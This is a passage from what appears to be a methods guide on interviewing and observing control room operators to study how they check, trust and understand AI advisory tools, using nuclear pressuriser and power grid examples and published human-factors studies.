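| 1:00 | Level alarm; controlling channel at 55, the other two at about 62 | None | Operator silences the alarm |
| 3:00 | Controlling channel at 43; charging flow high | "Coolant leak" | Supervisor opens the leak procedure |
| 4:15 | Controlling channel at 35, the other two at 63; pressure steady | "Coolant leak" | Operator opens the pressure trend |
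| 5:00 | Controlling channel at 31 | "Coolant leak" | Operator selects a healthy channel |

The entries come from system logs because people are poor at remembering when events happened and in what order, and here the order matters more than almost anything else. Cohen Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) also used records, fitting UK fire commanders with head cameras at 33 incidents and later using the footage to prompt their recollections. Horberry and colleagues showed control room operators at mineral processing plants trend graphs from the period of a disturbance to help them recall it. This method relies on operators being able to read the graphs, but only six of the operators in that study used trends to analyse how the main grinding mill was performing. The others said they seldom used them or didn't know how.

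The operator should describe the event once from memory before seeing the log or any other record of it. Operators who start with the log tend to explain its entries rather than describe what they remember. The unaided account also shows whether the operator mentions the AI without prompting.

A log records what was on the screen, but the operator may not have looked at it. Horberry and colleagues watched an operator read through two pages of alarms and pick out the one critical alarm among about 50 nuisance alarms. An alarm log would list them all alike. Clicks are better evidence of what the operator looked at when the display hides its details. On a screen like Cho and Lee's, the operator has to open a panel to see the other possible diagnoses, so a record of the panel opening is nearly a record of the operator checking them.

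If the AI is a language model, the plant has to save the operator's exact question, the reply, any documents the software retrieved and the version in use, because the same question may get a different answer later. If the AI runs on a separate computer, the analyst should also compare the clocks. When the AI's clock is 40 seconds slow, the log can make it look as if an idea came from the software when it came from the operator, and a fast clock can have the opposite effect.

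### What the operator believed before the message

Most of the adaptation is in the deepening sweep. The analyst pauses the account just before the AI's message and asks what the operator thought was happening. Without that answer, the analyst cannot tell whether an operator who later agreed with the AI was persuaded by it, had already reached the same view, or never looked at the screen.

Because of hindsight, an operator who now knows that the channel had failed will find it hard to recall how plausible a leak seemed at the time. The analyst can reduce this problem by revealing the timeline one row at a time. It also helps to ask about actions that leave a record, such as what the operator said to a colleague or which display they opened next, and to compare the answers with the log. Interviewing crew members separately provides a further check. Klein and MacGregor give another reason to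 do so, which is that experts may be unwilling to disagree with each other openly.

Interviewing cannot remove what the operator has learned since the event. If a technician has confirmed which channel failed, for example, the operator's memory of the first minutes is already suspect. The interview should therefore take place within days and, if possible, before the investigators report. A replay interview, in which the operator comments on a recording straight after a simulator run, leaves much less time for the operator's account to change.

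The second column of the table of probes contains published wording that is in use, and the last column contains an adaptation.

| Aim | Published probe | Source | Adapted probe for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the advice | "What were you noticing at that point?" | Roth and colleagues | Just before the message came up, what were you noticing, and what did you think was going on? |
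| Attention to the advice | "Why did you look at the guidance?" | Hoffman | What made you look at the AI's screen when you did? |
| Checks | "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" | Hoffman | What did you look at next? Does the software use that reading too? |
| Knowledge of AI limits | "How did you know if you could trust the guidance?" | Hoffman | What did you know about when this message tends to be wrong? |
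| Past experience | "How did this case relate to typical cases you have encountered?" | Hoffman | How had the software done in cases like this one? |
| Partial use | "Did you need to modify the guidance?" | Hoffman | Which parts of the advice did you act on? |
| Competing risks | "What were your overriding concerns at that point?" | Roth and colleagues | Which worried you more, ignoring a real leak or acting on a false one? |
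| What would have changed the decision | None | | Which reading would have changed your mind about the message? |
| Role of expertise | "How might a novice have behaved differently?" | Roth and colleagues | What might a newly licensed operator have done with that message? |
| Effect of the AI | "What might have happened differently at this point?" | Roth and colleagues | If that screen had been blank, what would you have done next? |

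Hoffman's questions about "guidance" are the published probes closest to AI advice. He doesn't define the word, but many of his examples come from weather forecasting, where guidance usually means the output of computer models. Forecasters have long had to decide whether to trust or alter that output, so there is more reason to expect these probes to work with operators who use AI advice than there is for most others.

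The analyst should ask "What did you look at next?", which lets an operator reply that they looked at nothing, rather than "Did you check the message?", to which every operator knows the right answer. The analyst should also have the operator list the readings they looked at before asking which readings the software uses, because asking about the software first would reveal the flaw in the advice.

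### Asking "what if"

The obvious question for the last sweep is what the operator would have done without the AI. The answers are the least reliable in the interview, because they describe something that never happened and it is more flattering to say "I'd have caught it anyway". Horberry and colleagues also met operators who refused to consider a suggested variation and answered that it "would never happen".

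Operators can imagine small changes to a past event more easily than they can imagine the event without the AI. An interviewer might ask what they would have done if the AI's message had come two minutes earlier or had listed an instrument fault as the second possibility, or if the other two channels had been on a different screen. To judge what would have happened without the AI, the analyst can look in the records for a similar fault from before the plant installed the tool or from a day when it was out of service. Such cases will be few and will differ in other ways, so to measure the AI's effect, researchers need to run crews through the same fault with and without it.

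### A short sample interview

In this invented interview about the pressuriser timeline, the operator's first account takes less than a minute. A level channel drifted, the crew selected another one, and the plant stayed at full power. The operator doesn't mention the AI's message. The analyst notes this but doesn't bring it up yet.

The analyst then lays out the timeline with everything from 3:00 onwards hidden and asks what the operator thought was happening. The operator answers, "Level going down. I hadn't got any further than that." When the analyst asks for other ideas, the operator remembers wondering about the letdown line. The operator hadn't looked at the other two channels.

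The analyst uncovers the next row, and the operator says, "It came up as a leak, and that fitted." The analyst asks what the operator looked at next. It was the charging flow, which was high, "and that's what you'd get with a leak". When the analyst asks which level reading the software uses, the operator supposes it uses all three.

The operator explains that they opened the pressure trend at 4:15 because the supervisor was working through the leak procedure and asked for the pressure. In the log, this looks like a sceptical check on the advice. The operator saw that the pressure was steady, said so aloud, thought it odd, and only then compared the three level channels.

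In the last sweep, the analyst asks what the operator would have done if the pressure had been falling slowly for some unrelated reason. The operator says they would have stayed with the leak explanation, "for a while, anyway". The analyst then asks what would have happened if the AI screen had been blank, and the operator answers, "I'd have gone to the other channels first. Probably." The analyst records this as a guess, because the operator had two minutes between the alarm and the message and didn't look at the other channels then.

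The log shows that this crew recognized the wrong advice in two minutes, but the interview suggests that luck played a part. The operator didn't know that the message depended on a single channel and mistook the charging flow for independent evidence. The check that helped was a step in the procedure for the wrong event. A training department could start correcting this operator's misunderstanding of the software right away, but more interviews would be needed to find out whether other operators share it.

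### When there is no event to discuss

Many plants have only just installed an AI advisory system, or have one that hasn't yet been conspicuously wrong. They can use the routine critical decision method, a version that uses ordinary cases. Barber, Crick and colleagues (2023) used it in *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* to find out why Canadian doctors examine the stomachs of patients with indigestion by camera when guidelines advise against it for most people under 60. They interviewed eight family doctors and four specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each, with one person asking questions and another taking notes. Each doctor talked through one case in which they had referred a patient for the examination or performed it, with the medical records to hand.

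No guideline covers most of the reasons the doctors gave. They wanted to reassure patients and rule out serious disease, and some thought the examination would eventually save money. One family doctor had learned of the province's recommended pathway for the condition only from the study's invitation email. Another searched for the pathway during the interview and couldn't find it.

An AI tool can go unused, and operators would be unlikely to report that as an incident. For a routine interview, the analyst could choose from the log one of the last few messages the tool displayed on the operator's shifts, then ask when the operator looked at it and what they did next. It is better for the analyst to choose than the operator, since people tend to pick cases that make a good story. The case should be only a few days old, because people soon mix up ordinary events.

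Hoffman's *recent case walkthrough* is shorter still. It begins with the interviewee's most recent problem and goes through a timeline and a few probes. He intends it mainly for analysts who are new to a field and need to win people's confidence. In the mineral processing study, Horberry and colleagues fitted short interviews into the operators' breaks, often over several sessions. They observed 20 operators for about 100 hours but saw few real incidents, so they also asked about variations on those incidents. When oversized rocks pushed a mill's power over its limit, they asked about that event and then about all the ways rock can vary in size, shape and density. An analyst could do the same with AI messages, asking first about one doubtful reading and then about every message that rests on a single sensor.

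Routine cases can show whether an operator would have been in a position to notice wrong advice, but not what the operator does when the advice is wrong. An operator who describes accepting five correct leak diagnoses without once comparing the level channels would probably have accepted a wrong one too, unless something else had alerted them.

Interviewers have no past cases to ask about at a plant that hasn't installed the advisory system. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) examines whether interviews about the past can help design work with advanced automation, and reports success in military and space operations with an approach that combines cognitive task analysis with other engineering methods. In that approach, the interviews show what is hard about the present work, and other sources are needed to work out what the future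 work will involve.

### Operators with a licence to lose

Operators who admit to following wrong advice may put their licence, their job or their standing with the crew at risk. Some will decline the interview, and others will recite the procedure. Horberry and colleagues often heard "I should have" and "he should have" from mining operators, who seemed readier to blame people, including themselves, than to consider the equipment. One interviewee took part of the blame for a collision and gave the rest to a colleague because neither had made radio contact, although engine noise and hearing protection had probably made the radio useless. An analyst who hears "I should have looked at the other channels" learns what the rule is, and can then ask what the operator was looking at instead and why that seemed sensible.

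Some published studies describe how they protected interviewees. Øvergård and colleagues explained their confidentiality measures and obtained written consent before each interview. Three of their incidents involved operators who had deliberately broken procedure, and one operator said, "We were both aware of it, but we chose to do it." This suggests that operators will admit to deliberate violations under those conditions, though it may have helped that no harm had resulted. Barber and colleagues had volunteers contact the research team directly, so that coworkers wouldn't know who had taken part. In a plant, the interviewers should also come from outside the operators' line of management, and the study should stay separate from any investigation into the event.

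Confidentiality is harder to keep in a control room than in a medical study. A timeline needs exact times to be useful, but anyone with the shift roster can use them to identify the crew. The analyst can keep the detailed version private and publish a composite with altered times, but then others can't check the evidence. If an operator reveals an unreported fault in a safety system, the analyst will have to tell the plant's management. The analyst should agree with management, the union and, if necessary, the regulator on which disclosures the analyst would have to pass on, and tell each operator before the interview starts.

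If operators still won't discuss their own events, Roth and colleagues suggest using simulated cases, similar problems or written incident reports. An incident from another plant, with the AI's message included, lets operators explain what they would have looked at without admitting any mistakes of their own. They will also judge someone else's event better than they judged their own while it was happening.

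## Interviews and observation of everyday and planned work

Most control room shifts produce no event that warrants an hour-long interview, but operators still form their habits with an AI tool on those shifts, including whether they look at it, what they compare it with and whether they mention it to anyone. Analysts can study this ordinary work through short structured interviews and by observing in the control room. Some of these methods also work before a plant has installed the tool, though the answers are then harder to trust.

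### Three short interviews

Applied cognitive task analysis consists of three interviews that a team at Klein's company developed for the US Navy in the 1990s. Navy course designers wanted to teach judgement as well as procedures, but they worked under time pressure, and the critical decision method takes a lot of practice. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the interviews and how the team arrived at them.

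In the *task diagram*, the interviewer asks an experienced person to break a task into three to six steps and point out which ones require difficult thinking. The interviewer draws the steps on a whiteboard and circles the hard ones. Militello says the whole interview takes 20 minutes or less. The team tried giving each hard step its own diagram, but dropped the idea because it added complexity for little gain.

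In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer collects short, real examples of expertise at the hard steps, using headings from research on experts, such as noticing things that others miss. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the person used and why a less experienced colleague would struggle. A fire commander in the project described an explosion in a strip of offices. The commander would search the office areas first, where people were most likely to be, while a novice would start at the source of the explosion, as trained.

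In the *simulation interview*, the person works through a challenging scenario and then names its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what seemed to be happening, which cues mattered, what the person would do and what mistakes a novice might make. The scenario can be on paper, since Militello and colleagues found, to their surprise, that realism mattered little as long as the scenario was challenging. They advise using an existing training scenario because writing a good one would probably require its own cognitive task analysis. Finally, the analyst sorts the answers from all the interviews into a table of difficult elements, why they are difficult, common errors, and useful cues and strategies.

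The team also tested whether beginners could conduct the interviews, which few developers of such methods had done at the time. Twelve psychology graduate students interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Specialists in the two jobs and cognitive psychologists then rated the results. According to Militello, students could collect relevant, accurate information about the workers' thinking after a six-hour workshop. A plant training instructor could probably learn the method as quickly.

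However, the test concerned material for training courses, and Militello and colleagues left it to others to adapt the interviews for system designers. They also dropped a fourth interview, on how a team shares information, because many of their intended users did not need it. A control room crew does need it, so an analyst there has to study teamwork another way, most obviously by observation.

### Adding the AI to the interviews

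The nearest published adaptation is a knowledge audit for human-machine teaming, which McDermott and colleagues at the US research organisation MITRE developed in 2018. Militello reports that Fitzgerald and colleagues later used it to study space domain awareness, which involves tracking objects in orbit. The suggestions that follow are extrapolated from the published interviews to control rooms and have not been trialled.

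The analyst should have the operator draw the task diagram before anyone mentions the AI. For a falling pressuriser level, the steps might be to notice the alarm, compare the instruments, diagnose the fault, choose a procedure and control the level. The analyst then asks where the AI comes in. One operator may put it beside the diagnosis. Another may put it beside the choice of procedure, because the supervisor likes to hear the tool's advice before opening one. A third may have to draw a new box, "check the message", which would be evidence that the advice has changed the task rather than just added information. Medical researchers have compared task diagrams in this way to show how bowel cancer screening varied between health systems.

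The knowledge audit needs more work. The left column of this table gives the published headings, and the right column gives an adapted question for each.

| Published heading | Question about the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing and predicting | When a message comes up, can you usually tell what set it off? |
| Situation awareness | What matters about the plant that the tool doesn't take into account? |
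| Perceptual skills | What have you noticed in a message that made you doubt it? |
| Tricks of the trade | Is there a quick check you make before you act on it? |
| Improvising | Have you used the tool for something it wasn't meant for? |
| Awareness of one's own thinking | Have you ever caught yourself leaning on it too much, or ignoring it? |
| Recognising anomalies | When did the advice not fit the rest of the board? |
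| Equipment limitations | When do you stop paying attention to it, and how did you learn that? |

The last question should produce the most useful answers if the interviewer follows it up. Suppose an operator says, "I ignore leak messages for ten minutes after we change over the letdown valves." The operator may have heard this from the vendor or a colleague, or concluded it from two false messages last winter. In the last case, the rule could easily be a superstition. The analyst can check it against the tool's log by counting how often leak messages after a changeover turned out to be wrong. The audit collects operators' beliefs about the AI's limits, and those beliefs need checking before they go into a training course.

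### Goals that exist only because of the AI

*Goal-directed task analysis* starts from what the operator is trying to achieve instead of from a sequence of steps. It suits work in which attention moves back and forth between several aims. As Roth and colleagues describe it, the interviewer asks an experienced operator for the goals of the job and breaks them into subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst writes the decisions it involves as questions, then lists the information needed to answer each one. This information has three levels: what the operator has to perceive, what it means in combination, and what is likely to happen next. A second interviewer organises the notes while the first keeps talking, and other operators then correct and extend the diagram. In the goal hierarchy for the power transmission centre, one subgoal is "Determine Remediation".

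The method leaves out technology by design. The analyst records what operators need to know, regardless of how they currently find it out, so that the result can guide the design of a new display. This is a drawback when studying AI advice. Operators have to decide whether a leak diagnosis is sound only because software makes such diagnoses, so an analyst who follows the method strictly will leave that decision out.

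One remedy is to go through the goals twice. The first pass is the ordinary one. In the second, the analyst asks what the operator has to find out or decide because the AI's screen is there. For the pressuriser case, the second pass might give this:

| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leak message fit the plant? | Pressure, all three level channels, reactor building sump | Whether they agree with a leak | How each would move if the leak were real |
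| Is the evidence behind it sound? | Which level channel the tool reads | That the charging flow is high because of the same channel | Whether the message would clear on a healthy channel |
| How long can we go on checking? | The controlling channel's reading and how fast it is falling | How far it is from 17 per cent | When the letdown will isolate |

In the timeline from the critical decision interview, the controlling channel stood at 43 per cent when the message appeared and was falling by about six points a minute, which left the crew a little over four minutes. Operators can work out the time left from the board, but no ordinary instrument shows which channel the tool reads. Designers can therefore take from the table a requirement that the tool's display show this channel.

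Roth and colleagues warn that goal-directed task analysis is less useful for jobs that will change dramatically or don't exist yet. Adding an AI adviser to an existing control room usually doesn't change the main goals, so the first pass should still be valid. The second pass requires operators who have used the tool.

### What operators don't mention

Like the critical decision method, these interviews rely on people's reports of their own thinking. Hutton and Militello (2000), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, acknowledge that researchers often hear warnings about such reports, but argue that they are no more or less problematic than any other kind of data. That may be true of reports about a decision the person thought hard about, but it is less convincing for a glance at a gauge. In the drifting-channel exercise, the operator who raised a hand might not have been able to say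 which reading had revealed the fault.

Observation can also show that a task which looks easy on paper is hard. Roth and colleagues give the example of controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand while a nuclear plant starts up. The procedure was a clear list of simple steps, yet the water level often went past its limit and tripped the plant. Roth and Woods watched and interviewed experienced operators in the 1980s and found that the task was hard because the level responds counter-intuitively to changes, the flow readings are poor at low power, and the operator controlling the water has to anticipate what two colleagues are about to do with the reactor and the turbine. The operators had worked out their own ways of coordinating that were not in the start-up procedure. The findings were used in training and new displays, and contributed to moves towards automatic control.

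Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns applied the same approach to routine monitoring, observing and interviewing nuclear operators at more than one plant during normal operation. According to a summary by Roth and colleagues, the operators had developed their own informal strategies for extracting information from alarms and displays. They monitored actively, so an AI tool is introduced into a control room where operators already have ways of finding out what matters. An analyst should learn those ways before installation, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell which of them the tool has displaced.

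Grid operators work in a similar way. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, spent two half-shifts in a control room of TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Koster observed eight operators and talked with four of them, saving questions for quiet moments. The operators formed ideas about the situation, then looked for confirmation across several systems, including load readings, forecasts, market prices and a weather site.

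During one event, the load on a line rose to 110 per cent. The senior operator opened the forecast, which showed no overload there. The alarms came in at 120 per cent. The operator tried two ways of rerouting the power in the study software, and neither worked well enough. Asking a power producer to reduce output would have taken too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload, but the grid might no longer survive the loss of one more component. The operator then arranged for two producers to cut back and, while waiting, looked for the cause, which was a facility that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 megawatts.

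The forecasting software gave the operator wrong information, but the operator relied on live readings that contradicted it. This was easier than in the pressuriser case, because nothing suggested that the readings were faulty. The event also shows how an AI tool that works correctly could still give bad advice if its input data is wrong. GridOptions, TenneT's AI tool for relieving overloads, calculates its plans from data in the same forecasting software, so a plan for that afternoon would presumably have left out the same 70 megawatts.

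Operators told Koster that they cross-checked because they were responsible for the outcome. They did it when there was time, but under pressure they sometimes watched only the load bars on the central screen. This suggests that checks on an AI's advice will also disappear when the room is busy. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single day's visits, and Koster, who was not allowed to film or photograph, relied mainly on notes and sketches.

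### An observation sheet for AI advice

Roth and colleagues provide a checklist for observers that includes standard practice, difficult parts of the work, home-made aids, departures from procedure and opportunities for error. They recommend pairing an observer who knows human factors with one who knows the plant. The checklist has no entry for AI advice. This sheet is an attempt to add one, and is meant to be used with a record of the time and content of each message.

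| Behaviour | What the observer records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Glance | An operator looks at the AI's screen without touching it | Whether they read it |
| Query | An operator opens a panel or types a question, with the exact wording | Why they wanted to know |
| Silent check | An operator looks at another indication within a minute of a message and says nothing | Whether the message prompted the look |
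| Remark | Anything said about the advice, to whom, and the reply | What the people who kept quiet thought |
| No visible response | Nobody does any of these within five minutes | Whether somebody saw the message anyway |

The observer should also note how busy the room was, for instance by counting the other alarms and phone calls in the same few minutes. At the next quiet moment, the observer can ask, "What made you look at the pressure trend?", without mentioning the AI.

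The silent check is the behaviour that matters most for catching wrong advice, and it is the hardest to identify. If an operator already looks at the pressure trend about once every five minutes, at irregular intervals, an observer who treats any look within a minute after a message as a check would be misled by chance looks after about 18 per cent of messages. To correct for this, the observer needs to count looks at the same display during periods without messages.

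Wrong advice is also rare. The tool in the earlier example gave 400 diagnoses a year, 20 of them wrong. In 100 hours of observation, an analyst would expect to see four or five diagnoses and have only about a one in five chance of seeing a wrong one. Observation can therefore show whether operators habitually check the advice, but it provides very little information about what happens when a check reveals a problem.

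People also behave differently when they know what the observer is interested in. Operators who hear that the study is about the AI will probably look at it more. If the analyst is really studying monitoring as a whole, with the AI as one part of it, telling the operators so will distort their behaviour less.

### GridOptions and its users

For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) ran sessions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. The operators answered a questionnaire about AI and worked through 11 small tasks, asking for help when they needed it. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help.

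Three of the eight then did some larger tasks on their own while the researchers recorded them. Two had been among the best performers and one had done less well. The researchers divided each recording into things the operator perceived, decided or did, put these on a timeline, and marked how abstract each one was, from a single switch to the overall situation. This method, the *Joint Control Framework*, comes from other research on people working with automation. Researchers can use it to compare what operators do with what the designers expected.

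| Measure (0 to 100) | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the designers' expectations | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |
| Success on the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

These figures show that the tool is easy to use, but they are weak evidence about reliance. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were comfortable, and workload may be higher on an evening with three overloads at once. Viebahn and colleagues point out that they included no situation in which the AI gave a poorer solution, and suggest testing whether operators can detect and deal with one. They also think that people who trust AI less might check it more.

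All 20 steps in the timeline take place in or around the tool. The operator opens it, chooses the data, finds the overloaded hours, compares strategies and looks up the switching actions. The operator never compares the forecast with live measurements or the weather, although Koster saw operators in a TenneT control room do this. The set tasks may have given them no reason to. The perfect match with the designers' expectations is a good sign only if the designers expected operators to do some checking.

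The one deviation was that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they open a drawing of the substation and read the exact switching actions, apparently because they already knew the actions. If so, they lost nothing. But an analyst can't tell from the recording whether an operator knows the actions or only assumes them. The analyst could easily check by asking the operator to describe the actions and then comparing the answer with the drawing together.

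### Asking about tools that nobody has used

When a plant has no AI tool yet, interviewers can ask only what people expect from one. For *Navigating the Future Control Room*, Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024) held hour-long online interviews with 16 specialists in nuclear and grid control, 12 in Sweden, three in Finland and one in Norway. Seven had worked as operators, and the others included human factors specialists and researchers.

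The interviewees' views on AI varied widely. A specialist in grid operation could not imagine how AI would manage such a complex system, while someone at a supplier thought the whole energy system might one day run itself. Another interviewee hoped that nuclear power would be the last industry to use AI for support. Eleven of the 16 thought that more automation could turn operators into observers.

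According to the interviews, grid operators often analyse incoming data separately and hold a short meeting when they disagree. Interviewees hoped that decision support would remove the uncertainty and the risk of differing views. But the meetings are also a check, because operators have to explain their conclusions to colleagues who reached different ones. If everyone reads the same AI recommendation first, they may disagree less and meet less often, whether or not the recommendation is right. An analyst can test for this by counting the meetings before and after the tool is introduced.

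Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, extended the study to 18 people and noticed that operators tended to describe the future as a continuation of changes they had already experienced. Most of the nuclear operators had seen little new technology, and Svensson suggests that this made it harder for them to imagine any. The human factors specialists talked about automation more than the nuclear operators did, perhaps because they follow the wider debate in the industry.

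Of 15 grid operators who completed a questionnaire, 12 expected more automated support tools to make their work more efficient, and 9 were optimistic about the tools. They complained, from experience, that they had too many tools, some of them outdated, and that new ones arrived without enough training. One operator expected automation to shift operators' skills towards fixing bugs and learning exactly how the algorithms work, and doubted that operators wanted to learn this. If that operator is right, teaching operators an AI's limits may be difficult, because much of that knowledge is about how the algorithm works.

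Interviews like these are good evidence of what operators fear, what they want and what problems they had with earlier tools. They don't reliably predict what operators will do when a message appears, because an operator who says "I'd always check it" is stating an intention about a tool they have never seen.

### Scenarios and mock-ups

Operators find it easier to talk about a definite situation. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, used this approach to plan a successor to the present way of working with GridOptions, in which operators could send the AI back to improve its plans. They started from two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which senior and regional operators thought aloud. These showed that the nature of the work depends on how far away the problem is. A day ahead there is plenty of time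 but the forecasts diverge, and close to real time the problem is clear but there is little time left. Koster and colleagues then wrote three scenarios in detail:

| Time frame | What the operator does | What the AI produces |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Tells the AI which area to work on and sets limits | One plan, within minutes |
| Same day | Weighs cost and risk, fixes some choices and asks for another round | A set of plans to apply in stages |
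| Day ahead | Compares diverging forecasts and looks for plans that suit several | Groups of plans for different forecasts |

The scenarios describe how the collaboration is supposed to go. In the real-time scenario, the AI detects an outage and warns the operator, who reads the warning and decides to act immediately. The scenario doesn't include a step where the operator confirms the outage on another system. Operators may well do this in practice, but an interface that follows the scenario closely would give them little help with it. An analyst could go through the scenario with operators, asking at each step what else they would look at, and then repeat it with a false warning.

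A paper mock-up can reveal more than a discussion about how operators respond to wrong advice. The analyst prepares pictures of the displays at several moments in the pressuriser case, one of them including the AI's message, and shows them in order. At each moment the operator says what seems to be happening and what they want to see next. The analyst gives a reading only when the operator asks for it, so the requests record which checks the operator made and whether they made them before or after the message. Some operators should get the same pictures without the message, because an operator who has already worked through the fault can't be tested on it again as if it were new. Other cases should contain a real leak and a correct diagnosis, so that operators don't learn to reject all the AI's advice.

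This is a simulation interview with an AI added, and it follows the advice of Roth and colleagues to use mock-ups when a system has no users yet. The finding that realism matters little needs more caution here because it came from interviews about skills that people already had. How far an operator relies on a tool probably depends on things a mock-up leaves out, such as a phone ringing, a supervisor waiting for an answer and a reactor that will actually trip.

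Language models are harder to mock up than diagnostic tools. Operators can ask them anything, so prepared answers soon run out. An analyst can instead connect a working model to invented plant data, but the plant may later buy a different model or a newer version, whose answers will differ.

Mock-ups also can't give an operator a history with the tool. The analyst can ask operators how their checks would change if the last forty leak messages had been right. Most will say they would go on checking, and they may believe it, but only operators who have seen forty correct messages over several months can show whether they still open the pressure trend.

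## Tests of what operators know about the AI's limits

An operator who has stopped opening the pressure trend after forty correct leak messages may or may not know when those messages go wrong. Watching the operator on a day when the advice is right won't show which, because knowing the AI's limits doesn't change what the operator does that day. An analyst has to prepare cases in which the advice would be wrong and ask the operator about them.

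AI limits are the conditions under which the AI's advice becomes unreliable. Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea, which *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) takes from Bansal and colleagues. The *error boundary* of a model *h* is a function that marks, for each input *x*, whether the output *h*(*x*) is correct:

*f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false}

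Nobody could list every condition under which a tool that reads dozens of instruments is wrong. An operator can still know a few of these conditions roughly, in plant terms, such as "wrong if the controlling level channel has failed".

### The limits to ask about

Five kinds of limit are worth testing with almost any tool. The examples are invented.

| Limit | Example from the pressuriser | What the operator needs to know |
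|---|---|---|
| Plant states missing from the training data | The data cover full power only, and the plant is starting up, when the normal level is lower | Which operating conditions the data cover |
| Sensor faults | The controlling level channel drifts low | Which channel the tool reads, and that the charging flow follows the same channel |
| Differences between simulator and plant | The real level signal is noisier than the simulated one | Which messages have proved right on the real plant |
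| Stale input | A data link freezes, and the tool goes on using a level from ten minutes ago | Where to see how old the data are |
| Confidence figures that don't match accuracy | Messages marked "95 per cent" are right 70 per cent of the time | How often messages with that figure have been right |

A simple diagnostic model can report only the conditions it has learned. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) describes a model that has learned three conditions of a machine. If the machine develops a fault outside those three, the model will report one of them anyway unless its designers have given it a way to signal uncertainty.

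Models can also fail on conditions close to those in their training data. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a model to forecast how a severe accident develops over 72 hours. All 11,000 of their cases came from one simulation program and covered one type of accident in one Korean reactor design. In about 4 per cent of the 1,100 cases kept back for testing, the forecast was worse than a flat line at the average value. These failures tended to lie far from the training data, and Jeong and colleagues could measure that distance from the forecast alone. A strict cut-off on the distance accepted 37 per cent of the forecasts, none of which had failed, and left the other cases to the slower simulation program. A crew with only minutes to act would have to rely on the instruments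 instead.

The same model needs as input the times when pumps stop and operators intervene. Nobody knows these times in advance in a live accident, so an operator reading such a forecast would need to know which crew actions it assumes.

The gap between simulator and plant is hard to judge from inside a control room. The best evidence on this gap comes from factory robots. In *FactoryNet* (2026), fault detectors trained on an uncalibrated simulation picked up no detectable sign of the faults on real robots. Calibrating the simulation to one fault on one robot raised the score for detection from motor current from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection from a second signal improved only when the simulation also copied the timing of the real data recorder, and none of these gains carried over to a different robot. An operator whose tool was trained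 on a simulator therefore has reason to ask which of its messages have proved correct on the plant.

An AI's limits also change over time. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, warns that a model can lose accuracy when the plant changes after training. An operator's knowledge of the limits can also go out of date after a plant modification or software update.

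Confidence figures may not replace the rest of the list. According to *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), they help people decide when to trust a particular prediction, but may not be enough to teach people where the AI tends to go wrong. Language models usually give no confidence figure, and Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) add in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* that a polished answer can suggest more certainty than is warranted.

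The analyst needs an answer key before testing operators, because without one the test can only show whether they agree with one another. The developer's documents should list the tool's inputs and the conditions its training data cover, and the tool's log shows how often each message has been right. If the vendor won't release the documents, the analyst can feed the tool faulty readings on a simulator and record what it displays.

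### Why "do you understand the system?" is a poor question

Most licensed operators would probably say they understand the AI system, and many would mean that they can work the screen. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) uses a distinction between *functional* mental models, which cover how to use a system, and *structural* ones, which cover how it works. For example, an operator can open every panel on a diagnosis display without knowing which level channel the tool reads.

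People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Block and Ragan, in *Micro-entries*, describe the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which a person's theory can seem complete until they try to write it down and find the gaps.

Even an honest "no" is of little use when operators are asked whether they know an AI's limits. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged whether videos showed stalled blood vessels, with help from an AI assistant. Afterwards, 72 per cent disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made. The researchers then asked which kind of vessel it got wrong more often. They had built three versions of the assistant with different mixes of errors, and in every group the most common answer was that it got both kinds wrong equally often. This answer came from 12 of 19 people with the balanced version, for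 which it was presumably correct, and 21 of 33 with the other two. The second question revealed a specific false belief that a trainer could correct.

Questions about the technology can also fail to show whether operators know the system's limits. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), people played a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and players with higher win rates estimated its abilities more accurately. The researchers concluded that understanding the technology isn't enough and that people also need to analyse how the AI behaves. An operator who can explain how a neural network works may still not know what the advisory system will display when a sensor drifts.

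### Predicting the message before it appears

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven methods for finding out how people understand a machine. They include drawing, explaining, predicting and sorting, although the paper's sorting method uses concepts and the version for operators uses cases. Asking operators for a case that would fool the AI extends one of the paper's interview probes. Using these methods for AI advice in control rooms is an adaptation, so an analyst should try them on two or three operators first.

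Prediction and sorting tasks should come before drawing and explaining, because people learn about a system by explaining it. The analyst prepares about 20 cases from the tool's log or from simulator runs. Each case is one page showing the readings up to just before the tool's message and a line giving the plant's true state, such as "the controlling level channel has failed low". Without that line, an operator could make a bad prediction simply by misdiagnosing the plant.

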